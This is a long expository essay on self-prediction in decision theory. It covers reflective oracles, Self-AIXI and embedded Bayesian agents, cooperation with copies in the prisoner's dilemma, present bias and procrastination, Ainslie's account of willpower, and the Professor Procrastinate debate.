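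Wyeth and colleagues show that the class they describe violates purity, using a strategy that goes through a list of all programs that can consult the oracle. In round *t*, the strategy asks the oracle whether program *t* is more likely than not to play heads, then plays tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. If program *t* is deterministic, the oracle answers correctly, so the strategy plays the opposite move. Every deterministic strategy in the class therefore makes a move in at least one round that this strategy never makes in that round, so none can serve as its deterministic version.

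Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a different obstacle in 2001. They added a small random amount, which can be any real number in some range, to each payoff in matching pennies. Nora has a reason to mix only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to her, and the chance of an exact tie is now zero. She therefore plays a definite side in every round, and so does her opponent. Like the two deterministic programs that had read each other, they can't both act on correct predictions.

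Wyeth and colleagues answer that their theorem covers only payoffs a program can compute, and a randomly chosen real number is almost never computable. The theorem therefore excludes Foster and Young's case rather than solving it. They also explain how ties can arise in the games the theorem covers. Some programs on the list run forever without choosing a move, but the oracle must still assign probabilities to their moves. It can assign them so that heads and tails are worth exactly the same to Nora.

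### What the players converge to

The results depend on how much the players know at the start. In the table, ε is any margin of error chosen in advance, however small.

| What the players know | How they choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The game and each other's strategies | Best response | An exact Nash equilibrium exists within the class |
| The game only | Best response to the mixture | From some round on, play is within ε of an approximate Nash equilibrium |
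| Neither | Thompson sampling | The chance that a player is within ε of a best response approaches 1 |

The second result requires a repeated game with computable payoffs in which everyone sees every move. Leike and colleagues had suggested that such a result was possible but didn't prove it, and they wrongly thought the players had to know that the others were Bayesian too. In matching pennies, players who care almost entirely about the current round will come close to mixing heads and tails evenly. This is surprising because a Bayesian player always has a deterministic best response, so she never needs to randomise.

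If the players don't know the game, a best response to their beliefs may not be enough. Meulemans and colleagues describe an agent that believes any departure from its usual behaviour would bring disaster, so it never tries one and never finds out that it is wrong. Thompson sampling avoids this problem. The agent picks one hypothesis at random, with probabilities equal to its current weights, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. This makes it try actions it would reject if it relied on its overall forecast.

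All these results assume that the players consult the same oracle. Two players with different oracles might never agree on how to forecast each other, because the oracles can differ in borderline cases. Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption critical and find it hard to justify for people, though they speculate that members of a common culture might share something like an oracle. The assumption is more natural for a single agent that uses one oracle to predict both itself and its surroundings.

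### Letting a self-model make the later choices

The grain of truth problem also arises for a single agent if it is uncertain about its own policy. Catt and colleagues describe a self-predicting agent called Self-AIXI. It is a variant of AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI gives some weight to every environment that a program could produce, and more weight to those with shorter programs. It plans by searching through all its possible future actions and observations. Self-AIXI learns about its environment in the same way but replaces most of the planning with a forecast of what it will do.

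For each act it could do now, Self-AIXI estimates how much reward it would get if it did that act and its self-model chose all its later acts. It then does the act with the highest estimate. In symbols, if *a* is the act, *e* what the agent observes next, *r* the reward and γ the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, the estimate is

*Q*(*a*) = expected value of [(1 − γ)*r* + γ*V*(*a*, *e*)],

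where *V*(*a*, *e*) is the value of the future with the self-model in charge.

Suppose an agent can go left and get 5, or go right and face a second choice between 10 and 0. AIXI would plan to go right and take the 10. Self-AIXI uses its self-model to predict what it would do at the second choice. If the self-model gives a probability of 0.4 to taking the 10, going right has an expected value of 4, so the agent goes left. With a probability of 0.9, the expected value rises to 9 and the agent goes right.

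An agent that goes left because of the 0.4 is wrong about itself. If it reached the second choice, it would take the 10 over the 0. But it never gets there, so it never observes the act that would correct its self-model.

Catt and colleagues explain that this method can work because each choice improves slightly on what the self-model would have done, and the self-model then learns to predict the improvement. Meulemans and colleagues extend the idea to agents that plan several steps ahead before handing over to the self-model. Once the self-model can predict an agent that plans ten steps ahead, planning another ten steps before handing over has the effect of planning twenty, and so on. In the example, planning two steps is enough, because the agent then makes the second choice itself and expects the 10.

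Catt and colleagues tested approximate versions of AIXI and the self-predicting Self-AIXI in five simple environments. The Self-AIXI version did better in three and equally well in the other two. This supports self-prediction as a practical method, but it doesn't establish the general result that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI.

### Correct self-predictions that still cost half the reward

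Catt and colleagues' proof of that result requires the agent's real policy to be among the candidates in its self-model, which is the grain of truth condition applied to oneself. They didn't construct a class of policies that meets this condition. Adding the missing policy to the class can fail for the same reason as in the game. The addition changes the self-model and therefore the agent's policy. Wyeth and colleagues meet the condition by using the class of strategies that can consult a reflective oracle.

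A self-model can mislead an agent even if it contains the agent's exact policy. Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between left and right, cares only about the current round, and has a self-model with three candidate policies.

| Candidate | First choice | Second choice | Starting weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | always left | takes the 10 | 0.5 |
| B | right one time in ten | takes the 10 | 0.2 |
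| C | right one time in ten | takes the 0 | 0.3 |

If the agent went right, it would rule out A. That would leave B and C with weights in the ratio 2 to 3, so the agent would expect to take the 10 with probability 0.4. Going right is therefore worth 4, and the agent goes left. Each left turn is further evidence for A, but B and C lose weight at the same rate, so going right is still worth 4 in every later round.

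The agent always goes left but would take the 10 if it got the chance, exactly as candidate A describes. After 50 rounds, A has a weight of about 0.995 and the self-model gives left a probability of about 0.9995. The agent predicts its own behaviour almost perfectly, yet it gets 5 in every round when it could get 10.

The proof excludes such cases by assuming that the agent is what Catt and colleagues call "sensible off-policy". The condition concerns how much the agent would expect to lose if its later choices followed its self-model instead of being the best ones. This loss after any act can exceed the loss after the acts the agent really takes only by a factor slightly less than 1/γ. In the example, the loss after going right is 6, because the self-model predicts only 4 out of a possible 10. After going left, there are no more choices in the round, so the loss is zero and no factor can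 bring it up to 6.

Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI meets this condition except in some exotic classes of environments. The environment in the example is not exotic, though the three candidates and their weights are artificial. A broad self-model that favours simple policies might avoid the problem. Wyeth and colleagues call the condition slightly unnatural and note that no one has proved it for any combination of policies and environments. Their own class of strategies includes the agent's policy in its self-model, but this doesn't solve the problem.

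Wyeth and colleagues also found a mistake in one of the formulas for Self-AIXI. To estimate the value of going right, the agent should update its self-model as if it had just gone right, which rules out A. The formula leaves out this update. With the original weights, A and B together have a probability of 0.7 of taking the 10, so the agent would value going right at 7 and would go right. This would make it a kind of causal decision theorist, because it would not treat going right as evidence about what sort of agent it is. Wyeth and colleagues think Catt and colleagues did not intend this version, because it conflicts with the rest of their paper.

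The causal version happens to do better here. The intended version avoids going right because only a worse agent would do so, like the robot that took $5 because only damaged robots took the $10.

### Predicting acts and observations with one model

Self-AIXI has one set of weights for candidate policies, which it updates on its acts, and another for candidate environments, which it updates on its observations. A simpler design would use a single model for the whole sequence of acts and observations. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines such an agent, called joint AIXI. It gives weight to every program that could produce the sequence, with more weight on simpler ones.

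Researchers had often assumed that this design would fail, and Wyeth and Hutter prove that it can. In their example, the agent outputs a 0 or a 1 at each step and the environment returns the same digit. A person would notice the pattern within a few steps, but for some sequences of actions, the agent's model never comes to reliably assign a high probability to the next observation matching the action just taken. Ordinary AIXI avoids this problem because it treats its actions as given and only has to predict the observations that follow.

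The difference comes from how the acts affect the weights. In the joint model, a program gains weight by predicting the agent's acts well, even if it predicts the environment badly. An awkward sequence of acts can therefore keep weight on the wrong programs.

The proof needs an adversary to choose sequences that no ordinary program can produce. Joint AIXI is too complex for any ordinary program to imitate, so it could in principle produce such a sequence, but Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether it would. They show that a standard correction fixes the problem for deterministic environments. The uncorrected model's probabilities for the next digit can add up to less than 1 because some programs stop producing output, and the correction rescales them to add up to 1. It is not yet known whether the correction also works for environments that involve chance.

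### One's own act as evidence about others

The embedded Bayesian agents of Meulemans and colleagues also use a single model. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that specifies the agent's own policy and everything around it, including other agents. When the agent acts, it learns something about which universe it is in, and this can change its forecast of the other agents.

Suppose Nora is about to play the prisoner's dilemma once against a close copy of herself. She considers two universes equally likely. In the first, she and her copy each cooperate with probability 0.95. In the second, they each cooperate with probability 0.05. In each universe their choices are independent, so neither affects the other. But if Nora cooperates, the probability of the first universe rises to 0.95, and the probability that her copy cooperates rises to 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.905. By the same calculation,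 if she defects, the probability that her copy defects is 0.905.

If *m* is the probability that her copy makes the same choice as she does, cooperating is worth 3*m*, because she gets 3 if they match and 0 otherwise. Defecting is worth *m* + 5(1 − *m*), or 5 − 4*m*.

| Probability of matching | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 5/7 (about 0.714) | 2.14 | 2.14 |
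| 0.905 | 2.72 | 1.38 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

Cooperating is therefore the better news when the probability of matching exceeds 5/7. This threshold depends on the payoffs, and it is 3/4 with the payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 that Meulemans and colleagues use. The players must resemble each other strongly to reach it. If each player cooperated with probability 0.8 in the first universe and 0.2 in the second, the probability of matching would be 0.68, which is below both thresholds, and Nora should defect.

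Meulemans and colleagues argue that an agent should expect to find others like itself, because AI systems may be copies of the same model, organisms share genes, and agents that face similar tasks may arrive at similar solutions. They also argue that it takes less information to describe a universe where two agents run the same program than one where they run unrelated programs, so a prior that favours simple universes gives extra weight to those with similar agents. They prove that such a prior always creates some link between the agent's policy and its surroundings, but the link may be too weak to bring the probability of matching above 5/7 in a particular game.

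They measure the link in bits. For a universe with weight *w*(universe), the degree of similarity is

log₂ [*w*(universe) / (*w*(policy) × *w*(environment))],

where the last two weights are the totals for that policy and that environment across all universes. In the first example, the universe, Nora's policy and her copy's policy each have a weight of one half, so the degree of similarity is one bit. The bound on total log loss is also one bit lower for Nora than for an agent that starts with the same beliefs about each player separately. Averaged over the universes she considers possible, her forecasts are at least as good as that agent's. But she may do worse in a universe where the players are less alike than she expects.

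### What happens once the agents know themselves

Cooperation is harder to sustain when Nora meets her copy repeatedly, because the more she learns about her own policy, the less a single choice changes her beliefs about it. Suppose both cooperate in the first round. The first universe now has a weight of about 0.997. If Nora defects in the second round, this is probably one of the rare defections that happen in a cooperative universe. Her copy would still cooperate with probability 0.905, so defecting is worth 4.62, compared with 2.85 for cooperating. If she considers only the current round, she should defect.

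This changes if Nora also considers universes in which she and her copy run the same deterministic program. One such program might cooperate in the first round and defect in the second. If she defects in the second round, she rules out every universe in which a deterministic program makes her cooperate in that round, and the universe with this program becomes more probable. Her forecast of her copy then depends on the universes that remain. If her copy will almost certainly cooperate when she does, cooperating is worth about 3. Defecting is worth 5 − 4*d*, where *d* is the probability that her copy defects if she does. Cooperating is then better whenever *d* is more than one half.

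If Nora keeps cooperating, she never finds out whether her estimate of *d* is right. Like the agent that always goes left, she relies on a forecast for a situation that never occurs, but unlike that agent's forecast, hers may help her. Two copies who both believe that if one defects, the other will as well, cooperate and get 3 each in every round. Two who believe they choose independently defect and get 1 each.

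Meulemans and colleagues use the term "subjective embedded equilibrium" for the state where such agents end up. Each agent's policy is then a best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including beliefs about itself and about how its acts are linked to those of others. The definition builds on Kalai and Lehrer's subjective equilibrium, in which nothing that happens during play contradicts anyone's beliefs, though the beliefs may be wrong about what would happen otherwise. It also draws on an equilibrium proposed by Spohn, in which players' acts can depend on one another, although Spohn denies that agents have probabilities for their current options.

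Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded Bayesian agents whose beliefs contain a grain of truth come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. They show that agents can meet this condition using either reflective oracles or a universal predictor they construct, which can reason about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. They also define an embedded equilibrium, in which the agents' beliefs about their similarities must be correct, and which agents converge to only under further conditions.

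The distinction matters less for ordinary Bayesian players in a repeated game. Kalai and Lehrer showed that for every subjective equilibrium there is a Nash equilibrium that produces exactly the same play. This fails when the players must also learn the payoffs from experience, because a false belief about an action they haven't tried can keep them playing in a way that no Nash equilibrium would produce.

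### The causal decision theorist's objection

A causal decision theorist would say that Nora confuses evidence with influence. Nothing she does can change her copy's choice, so she should evaluate both options using the same probability *x* that it cooperates. Cooperating is then worth 3*x* and defecting 5*x* + (1 − *x*), so defecting is better by 1 + *x* whatever *x* is. If cooperating makes her more confident that her copy will cooperate, she has only learned that she was in a better position than she thought, and she would have earned more by defecting.

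Meulemans and colleagues can reply that two copies who reason like Nora get 3 each, while two causal reasoners get 1 each. The causal theorist can answer that the first pair do better because each faces a more generous opponent, and that either would have got 5 by defecting alone. But if the copies are exact and deterministic, neither can defect alone, so the disagreement is about whether Nora should consider an outcome she knows can't happen. The convergence theorems don't settle this, because they show only what evidential reasoners will do, not whether they are right to do it.

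Meulemans and colleagues give two main reasons for building their agents this way. It opens new routes to cooperation, and it suits current AI models, which estimate the probability of what comes next given what came before and do not easily allow for causal interventions. The first reason won't persuade someone who thinks this kind of cooperation is a mistake. The second is a practical reason to expect AI systems to reason this way, but it doesn't show that they should.

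### A test with learning agents

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. One of their methods, predictive policy improvement, follows the ideas of Meulemans and colleagues. A neural network learns to predict the agent's own acts together with its observations and rewards. To choose an act, the agent starts with the network's forecast and shifts probability towards acts with higher estimated value, multiplying each act's probability by exp(β*Q*), where *Q* is the estimated value and β controls the size of the shift. If the network gives both acts equal probability and β*Q* is higher by 1 for cooperating, the agent cooperates about 73% of the time. The network then trains on the resulting games, so the agent's self-model keeps up with its improved policy.

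During training, each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple opponents, which cooperated with fixed, randomly chosen probabilities that depended only on the previous round. The agents weren't told which kind of opponent they faced. On average over ten repetitions of the training, the learning agents learned to cooperate with each other.

Weis and colleagues traced this cooperation to extortion rather than to reasoning about copies. They first trained an agent only against the simple opponents, and it learned to work out an opponent's habits during a game and adapt to them. They then trained a second agent against a fixed copy of the first. The second agent learned to exploit this adaptability by steering the first into cooperating on terms that gave the second a larger share of the rewards. When two such extortionists trained against each other,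 each pushed the other into cooperating more.

The agents ended up defecting if they trained only against another learning agent. They also defected if they were told at the start whom they were facing, because they then didn't need to work it out during the game. If they had cooperated because they recognised a similar agent, this information should have helped them cooperate.

Agents trained with advantage actor-critic, a standard method that doesn't use a world model to predict the agent's own acts, also learned to cooperate in the same conditions, so self-prediction wasn't necessary for the result. Repeated games also give even a causal reasoner grounds to cooperate, since her act in one round can influence what her opponent does in the next. A single round between copies would better test whether an agent treats its own choice as evidence.

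## Predicting the choices of one's later selves

Someone who makes plans is playing a kind of repeated game with herself. Suppose Nora decides on Sunday night to get up at six. Her later self will make the actual choice when the alarm rings, and by then staying in bed may look much more attractive. On Sunday, Nora can forecast that choice as she would forecast someone else's. Even Levi and Spohn, who deny that she has probabilities for a choice she is making now, allow her to have them for a later choice.

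*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) gives the example of someone asked on 1 February whether she would rather do seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April or eight hours on 15 April. She will almost certainly choose the seven hours, but when 1 April comes, she is likely to put the work off.

The economist Robert Strotz analysed such reversals in the 1950s. According to the forum post *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* (2026), he found that people avoid them only if they discount the future exponentially, meaning that each extra day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same percentage. The two dates in April are always a fortnight apart, so an exponential discounter ranks them the same way no matter when we ask her.

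Economists usually model a person whose preferences shift as a series of players, one for each day. Each day's self does what looks best to her, and her later selves make the later choices.

### Present bias

A simple formula captures the shift. If *u*ₜ is how good day *t* is for Nora, then on day *t* she values her options by

*u*ₜ + β(*u*ₜ₊₁ + *u*ₜ₊₂ + …).

She has a present bias if β is below 1. With β = 0.5, everything from tomorrow on counts half. In February she counts the seven hours of work as 3.5 and the eight hours as 4, so she prefers the seven. On 1 April she counts them as 7 and 4, so she waits. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced the formula in 1968 to describe how much one generation cares about those that follow, and David Laibson later applied it to a single person. The full formula also discounts each further day by a constant factor, which O'Donoghue and Rabin leave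 out of their 1999 examples.

Nora also needs to predict her later selves' choices to choose well today, much as Self-AIXI uses a self-model to predict its later actions. Let β̂ be her estimate of her later selves' β. She is sophisticated if β̂ = β, meaning she knows exactly how biased she will be. She is naive if β̂ = 1, meaning she expects to have no present bias from tomorrow on. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, call her partially naive if β̂ lies between β and 1, meaning she knows she will be tempted but underestimates how much.

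### One report and four films

Suppose Nora has to write a report on one of the next four Saturdays, and will miss that day's film at the local cinema. The films get better each week, and she values them at 3, 5, 8 and 13. She will receive the same reward later, whichever Saturday she writes the report. Without a present bias, she would write it on the first Saturday.

If she is sophisticated and β is 0.5, we can find out what she will do by starting from the end:

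1. On the fourth Saturday, she has to write the report, at a cost of 13.
2. On the third, writing costs 8 and waiting costs half of 13, or 6.5. She would wait.
3. On the second, she knows that if she waits now, she will wait again next week and miss the best film. Writing costs 5 and waiting costs 6.5, so she writes.
4. On the first, writing costs 3 and waiting costs half of 5, or 2.5. She waits.

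She therefore writes the report on the second Saturday.

The naive Nora expects to write it next week if she doesn't write it now. On the first Saturday, she compares a loss of 3 from writing now with 2.5 from writing next week, and waits. She compares 5 with 4 on the second Saturday and 8 with 6.5 on the third, and waits both times. On the fourth, she has to miss the best film. She knew how much she would mind missing each film, and her only mistake was expecting that she would write it the following week.

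Sarver (2024), in *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, works out what happens for every estimate in between, while Nora's real β stays at 0.5.

| Her estimate, β̂ | What she expects to do if she still has the report to write | When she writes it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to just under 8/13 (about 0.615) | write on the second Saturday, wait on the third | second Saturday | 5 |
| 8/13 to just under 5/8 (0.625) | wait on the second, write on the third | first Saturday | 3 |
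| 5/8 to 1 | write on the second or the third | fourth Saturday | 13 |

Suppose her estimate is 0.62. She expects that on the third Saturday she would write the report, because 8 is slightly less than 0.62 × 13, or 8.06. She also expects that on the second Saturday she would wait for the third, because 0.62 × 8 is 4.96, slightly less than 5. So on the first Saturday she compares 3 for writing the report now with half of 8, or 4, for waiting, and she writes it at once. She is wrong about the third Saturday, when she would have waited, but this mistake leads her to the least burdensome outcome.

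Raising her estimate from 0.5 to 0.6 therefore changes nothing, but raising it from 0.62 to 0.63 increases the cost from 3 to 13. Sarver proves that for any particular task, a small enough error in β̂ doesn't change what the agent does. But any error, however small, is harmful in some task.

For example, suppose Nora's β is 0.9 and she estimates it at 0.92. She has a task that costs 10 today and 10% more with each day of delay, and the deadline is far off. Doing it tomorrow would cost 11, which feels like 9.9 today, so she waits. She expects to do it tomorrow, because she thinks the next day's cost of 12.1 will then feel like 11.13. In fact it will feel like 10.89, so she will wait again. After 25 days of waiting, the task costs 108. If she had known her real β, she would have done it on the first or second day.

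Knowing β exactly isn't always enough to predict one's later choices either. Suppose Nora would rather do a task tomorrow than today, but would rather do it today than the day after tomorrow, and there is no deadline. Her preferences are consistent with two forecasts. In one, she acts on odd days and waits on even ones, and in the other she does the reverse. Sarver points out that if she believes the first forecast on even days and the second on odd days, she will always expect to act tomorrow and will never do the task. O'Donoghue and Rabin exclude this case by assuming that she keeps to one forecast.

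A naive person might learn from experience that she procrastinates. O'Donoghue and Rabin accept that this objection has some merit, but note that people can know they are usually too optimistic about finishing projects and still be too optimistic about the current one.

### How a better option can lead to no action

An overoptimistic self-model can also make having more choice harmful. Suppose Nora, who is naive and has β = 0.5, can set up a savings plan by following a friend's advice. This takes 5 in effort and then brings in 6 a day for the next hundred days. If she waits until tomorrow, the effort feels like 2.5 and the lost day's income feels like 3. The total of 5.5 is more than 5, so she sets up the plan today.

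Now suppose she could instead study the market and choose a plan that would take 20 in effort and bring in 10 a day. This plan is clearly better over a hundred days, so she intends to choose it. But if she waits until tomorrow, she counts the effort as only 10 and the lost income as 5, and the total is less than the 20 she counts for doing it today. She therefore puts it off each day until only a few days of income are left. The quick plan would have brought her nearly 600.

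O'Donoghue and Rabin use this kind of reasoning to explain why an employee might join a company pension scheme at once if it offered a single investment, but keep postponing the decision if it offered several. They also show that people may procrastinate more over important goals than trivial ones, because they make more ambitious plans when the goal is important.

### When knowing oneself makes things worse

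The advantage an accurate self-model gives in these examples can disappear if the reward comes first. Suppose Nora has a coupon for one of the four films, which are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her. With no present bias, she would wait for the last film. If she is naive, she waits two weeks and then sees the third film, because 8 now is worth more to her than half of 13.

If she is sophisticated, she knows that she would give in on the third Saturday. On the second, she would therefore be choosing between 5 now and half of 8, so she would give in then too. On the first, she therefore chooses between 3 now and half of 5, and she sees the worst film. All her forecasts are correct, but she gets 3 while the naive Nora gets 8. O'Donoghue and Rabin compare this to a prisoner's dilemma repeated a fixed number of times, where the certainty that both players will defect in the last round undermines cooperation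 in every earlier one.

They prove that even a very small present bias can do great harm to naive people when costs come first, and to sophisticated people when rewards come first. They measure the harm by what the person would prefer if she gave every day equal weight. In some cases the person gets an outcome that all her selves consider worse than another, so the objection that this measure favours one self over the others doesn't apply to those cases.

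A sophisticated agent may even choose an option that it would judge bad on any day. Suppose Nora must do a task once in the next three days. Doing it on the first day brings no reward and a later cost of 1. Doing it on the second brings an immediate reward of 5 and a later cost of 8, and doing it on the third brings a reward of 1 and no cost. On the first day she would like to wait for the third, but she knows that the immediate reward will tempt her on the second. She therefore does the task on the first day, because a later cost of 1 is better than the net loss of 3 she expects if she waits.

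She would do better if she could bind her later selves. O'Donoghue and Rabin mention alcohol clinics and Christmas clubs, savings schemes that keep people's money out of reach until December. A fully naive person would never pay for such constraints, because she sees no danger in keeping her options open. People do pay for them, which suggests that they partly know their own weaknesses.

### Willpower as recursive self-prediction

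Nora may also be able to influence her later selves without binding them, if they take her choice today as a sign of what they will do. Ainslie's *Recursive Self-Prediction* explains willpower this way. It starts from evidence that people and animals discount the future along a hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply over the first short delay and then more and more gradually. In a simple version, a reward of size *A* after *D* days is worth *A*/(1 + *D*) now.

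Suppose that each evening Nora can stay up late, which is worth 6 to her immediately, or go to bed on time and have a good day tomorrow, which is worth 10 when it comes. In the evening, the one-day delay halves the value of the good day to 5, so she stays up. A day earlier, when both benefits were further away, staying up was worth 3 to her and going to bed on time was worth 3.33. So each day she intends to go to bed on time the next evening, but when that evening comes she stays up.

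Now suppose she believes that she will do the same for the rest of the week as she does tonight. She is then choosing between seven late nights and seven early ones. For tonight, staying up is worth 1 more to her than going to bed on time, but for each of the following evenings, going to bed on time is worth between 0.3 and 0.5 more. Over the whole week, going to bed on time is worth 17.2 to her and staying up 15.6, so she goes to bed.

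She doesn't need to be certain that her later choices will match tonight's. She values early nights on the six later evenings at about 2.6 more in total than late ones, but she values an early night tonight at 1 less than a late one. She should therefore go to bed early tonight if doing so raises the probability of each later early night by more than about 38 percentage points. If she is sure that she will go to bed on time tomorrow whatever she does tonight, or sure that she won't, she has no reason to go to bed early tonight.

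Ainslie compares these choices to moves in a repeated prisoner's dilemma between a person's selves. In his view, the extra motivation that comes from treating tonight as a test case is what people experience as willpower. His account doesn't need a governing faculty, such as the ego, that evaluates future choices consistently. Conventional theories assume one, according to his *Précis of Breakdown of Will* (2005). Scott-Kakures (2002), reviewing *Breakdown of Will*, describes the will in this theory as a bargaining situation among interests that exist at different times.

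A causal decision theorist would object if Nora went to bed early only because it was a good sign for tomorrow, just as he objects when she cooperates with a copy of herself. The objection is weaker here because tomorrow's Nora will remember what she did tonight. If a good record makes her more confident, and confidence gives her a reason to keep the record going, then going to bed early tonight helps cause her to do the same on later nights. The objection still applies if tonight's choice is only evidence of how strong-willed she already was.

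*"Eyes Open" Self Control* argues that the β formula is a poor model of this process, and that the relatively high tail of the hyperbolic curve gives distant rewards enough weight to motivate it. The bedtime example doesn't depend on this difference, though. If β is 0.5 and Nora doesn't discount further delays, tonight she again values staying up at 6 and going to bed at 5, but for each later evening she values going to bed 2 higher than staying up. The two models would differ more if she also discounted later days heavily.

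On Ainslie's account, a small change in what Nora expects of herself can greatly affect what she does, so nobody can predict her choice from the rewards alone. In a paper on addiction, Ainslie suggests that recursive self-prediction is the likely source of both the strength of the will and our experience of it as free.

### Failing because one expects to fail

The same process can work against her. Suppose Nora is sure that she will stay up late for the rest of the week whatever she does tonight. She would lose 1 by going to bed now and gain nothing, so she stays up. Tomorrow's Nora has one more late night on her record, makes the same forecast and stays up too. Every forecast is correct, and no evening's Nora can do better by changing only her own choice, even though each would prefer a whole week of early nights.

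Going to bed on time is also stable if Nora expects each evening that she will keep doing it until she misses a night, and never afterwards. Her preferences are the same in both cases, and only her forecasts differ. However, the good pattern requires that she not foresee a last evening. If she knew that the series would end on Sunday, she would stay up that night regardless. Going to bed on time on Saturday would then no longer help her do so on Sunday, so she would stay up on Saturday too, and so on back to the first evening, as with the film coupon.

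*Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* describes a man named Dean who thinks of himself as hard-working. He stays up late because he doubts that tomorrow's Dean would work hard even after a good night's sleep. Another character, Charlie, has a lax day after a late night, feels guilty about going to bed early, and stays up again.

The post shows that an agent can distrust its later selves even if its preferences don't change over time. In its formal model, all the selves want the same total reward, and each chooses the best act given its beliefs about its successors. The agent can do badly even when those beliefs are entirely correct. In the post's example, the agent follows a poor routine because each self expects its successors to punish any departure forever. The post raises the question of whether they would carry out this threat if one self departed from the routine anyway.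 Nora stays up late without any such threat, because staying up is the best choice for anyone who is sure she will stay up tomorrow.

To escape, Nora has to go to bed on time when her own forecast gives her no reason to. One early night may not be enough, since after years of late ones it is weak evidence and may raise her estimate for the next night by much less than 38 points. The post suggests that an identity could replace these calculations. A recovering alcoholic, for example, may refuse a drink because being sober is part of who she is, without considering how drinking would affect her later forecasts. This is plausible, but the post offers it as a conjecture and doesn't explain how someone who distrusts herself would acquire such an identity.

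### Professor Procrastinate

In 1986 the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter asked whether someone who can foresee that she will fail should plan around the failure or just resolve not to fail. In their example, an editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person to review it and has the time. The best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, although nothing prevents him from doing so. That would be the worst outcome, because if he declines, someone else will write an adequate review.

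Jackson and Pargetter think the professor ought to decline the review. Philosophers call their view actualism, because it judges his options by what he would actually do next. Possibilists think he ought to accept, because he can accept and then write the review. Unlike the professor, who knows his own habits, the naive people described in *Procrastination on Long-Term Projects* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2002) put a lot of effort into starting a project and then never finish it. This happens when the later stages take more effort than the earlier ones.

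White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, asks what a person should do given what she can foresee about herself. One answer, which White finds in Jackson's later work, is that she should choose the option with the highest expected value and treat her own later choices like any other uncertain event. Suppose a professor is asked to write a review. His review would be worth 10, another reviewer's 6 and no review 0. If he would write the review with probability *p* after accepting, then accepting is worth 10*p* and declining is worth 6, so he should decline if *p* is below 0.6.

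### The charge of evasion

This answer can look like an excuse. White imagines a friend who comes into some money and says he will probably gamble it away. When we tell him to save it, he agrees that this would be better, but says he was only making a prediction. He is speculating about his own conduct when it is his to decide.

Berislav Marušić, who compared the two runners, calls this epistemic evasion. On his view, if it is up to someone whether she will do something, she should settle the question by considering the reasons for doing it. If she consults the evidence about herself instead, she treats the matter as though it were not up to her.

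White replies with the example of someone who wonders whether to phone her mother on Mother's Day. A friendly call would be best, but she knows from experience that she would probably say something cruel, so she sends an email instead. She can't decide now how she would speak on the phone, because she expects to abandon any resolution she makes. But she can still accept that she would be choosing her words and would be to blame for them.

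This reply is good because the forecast concerns a later choice, and it would be irresponsible to risk hurting her mother to avoid thinking badly of herself. Such a forecast also doesn't have to settle what to do now. White describes a criminal, Green, who stands outside a police station and thinks that if he goes in to confess, he will probably leave without speaking. Confessing may be so important that he should go in anyway.

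### Coping with a failing and taking advantage of it

White nevertheless thinks that calculating expected value permits too much. Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets, expects to reveal a friend's embarrassing secret eventually, so he tells it now, while it will get a laugh. Someone on a strict diet expects to give up soon, so he eats the pizza at lunch. Both reason like the sophisticated Nora, who used her coupon on the worst film because she knew she would give in the following week.

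White proposes that someone who expects to fail may choose the second-best option only if she can justify it without relying on reasons that the best option would have required her to set aside. He calls this an anti-opportunism constraint. The person who sends the email meets it, because she acts for the sake of her mother's feelings, which are also the reason a friendly call would have been best. Pierre does not, because he acts for the sake of a laugh, which his duty to his friend already outweighed.

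A small change to the professor's case shows what the constraint adds. Suppose that declining also gives him some free weeks, worth 2 to him, which he would lose by accepting whether or not he finished the review. Accepting and writing is still best, at 10 compared with 8 for declining. If *p* is 0.7, accepting has an expected value of 7, so he should decline under the expected-value rule. White's constraint excludes the free weeks because they would not have justified declining if he were reliable. Declining then counts as only 6, so he should accept. If *p* is below 0.6, he may decline under either rule.

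Someone who cares only about results will object that the constraint makes the professor give up an option worth 8 for one worth 7. White answers that a person's own faults shouldn't give him a permission he would otherwise lack. An unreliable reviewer shouldn't be allowed to decline for the sake of the free weeks if that reason wouldn't be good enough for a reliable one. This is persuasive when the failure harms someone else, as it does Pierre's friend, but less so when only the person himself stands to gain or lose, as with the diet.

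The constraint doesn't cover White's last case. Patty is trying to quit smoking but keeps a nearly full pack of cigarettes, because she will probably start again and would then have to spend $10 on another. Saving money is compatible with quitting, so she isn't taking advantage of her weakness. But throwing the pack away would make her more likely to succeed. If she thinks she has an 80% chance of relapsing, keeping the pack saves her about $8 on average. If quitting is worth more than $800 to her, throwing the pack away is worthwhile even if it raises her chance of quitting by only one percentage point.

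White is unsure whether the case requires a further rule, since expected value may already explain what is wrong with keeping the pack. He is inclined to think that someone pursuing a difficult goal should first look for the plan with the best chance of success, and only then consider how to limit the harm of failing. Ainslie's theory suggests another reason for Patty to throw the cigarettes away. Each sight of the pack reminds her that she expects to fail, and that expectation may weaken her reason for refusing the next cigarette.

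## How well people and language models predict their own choices

An agent has privileged access to itself if it can predict its own behavior better than an observer with the same outside information can. The professor who keeps postponing his reviews predicts what he will do from his own record. An editor who has dealt with him for years has the same record, and if her predictions are as good as his, he has no privileged access in this respect.

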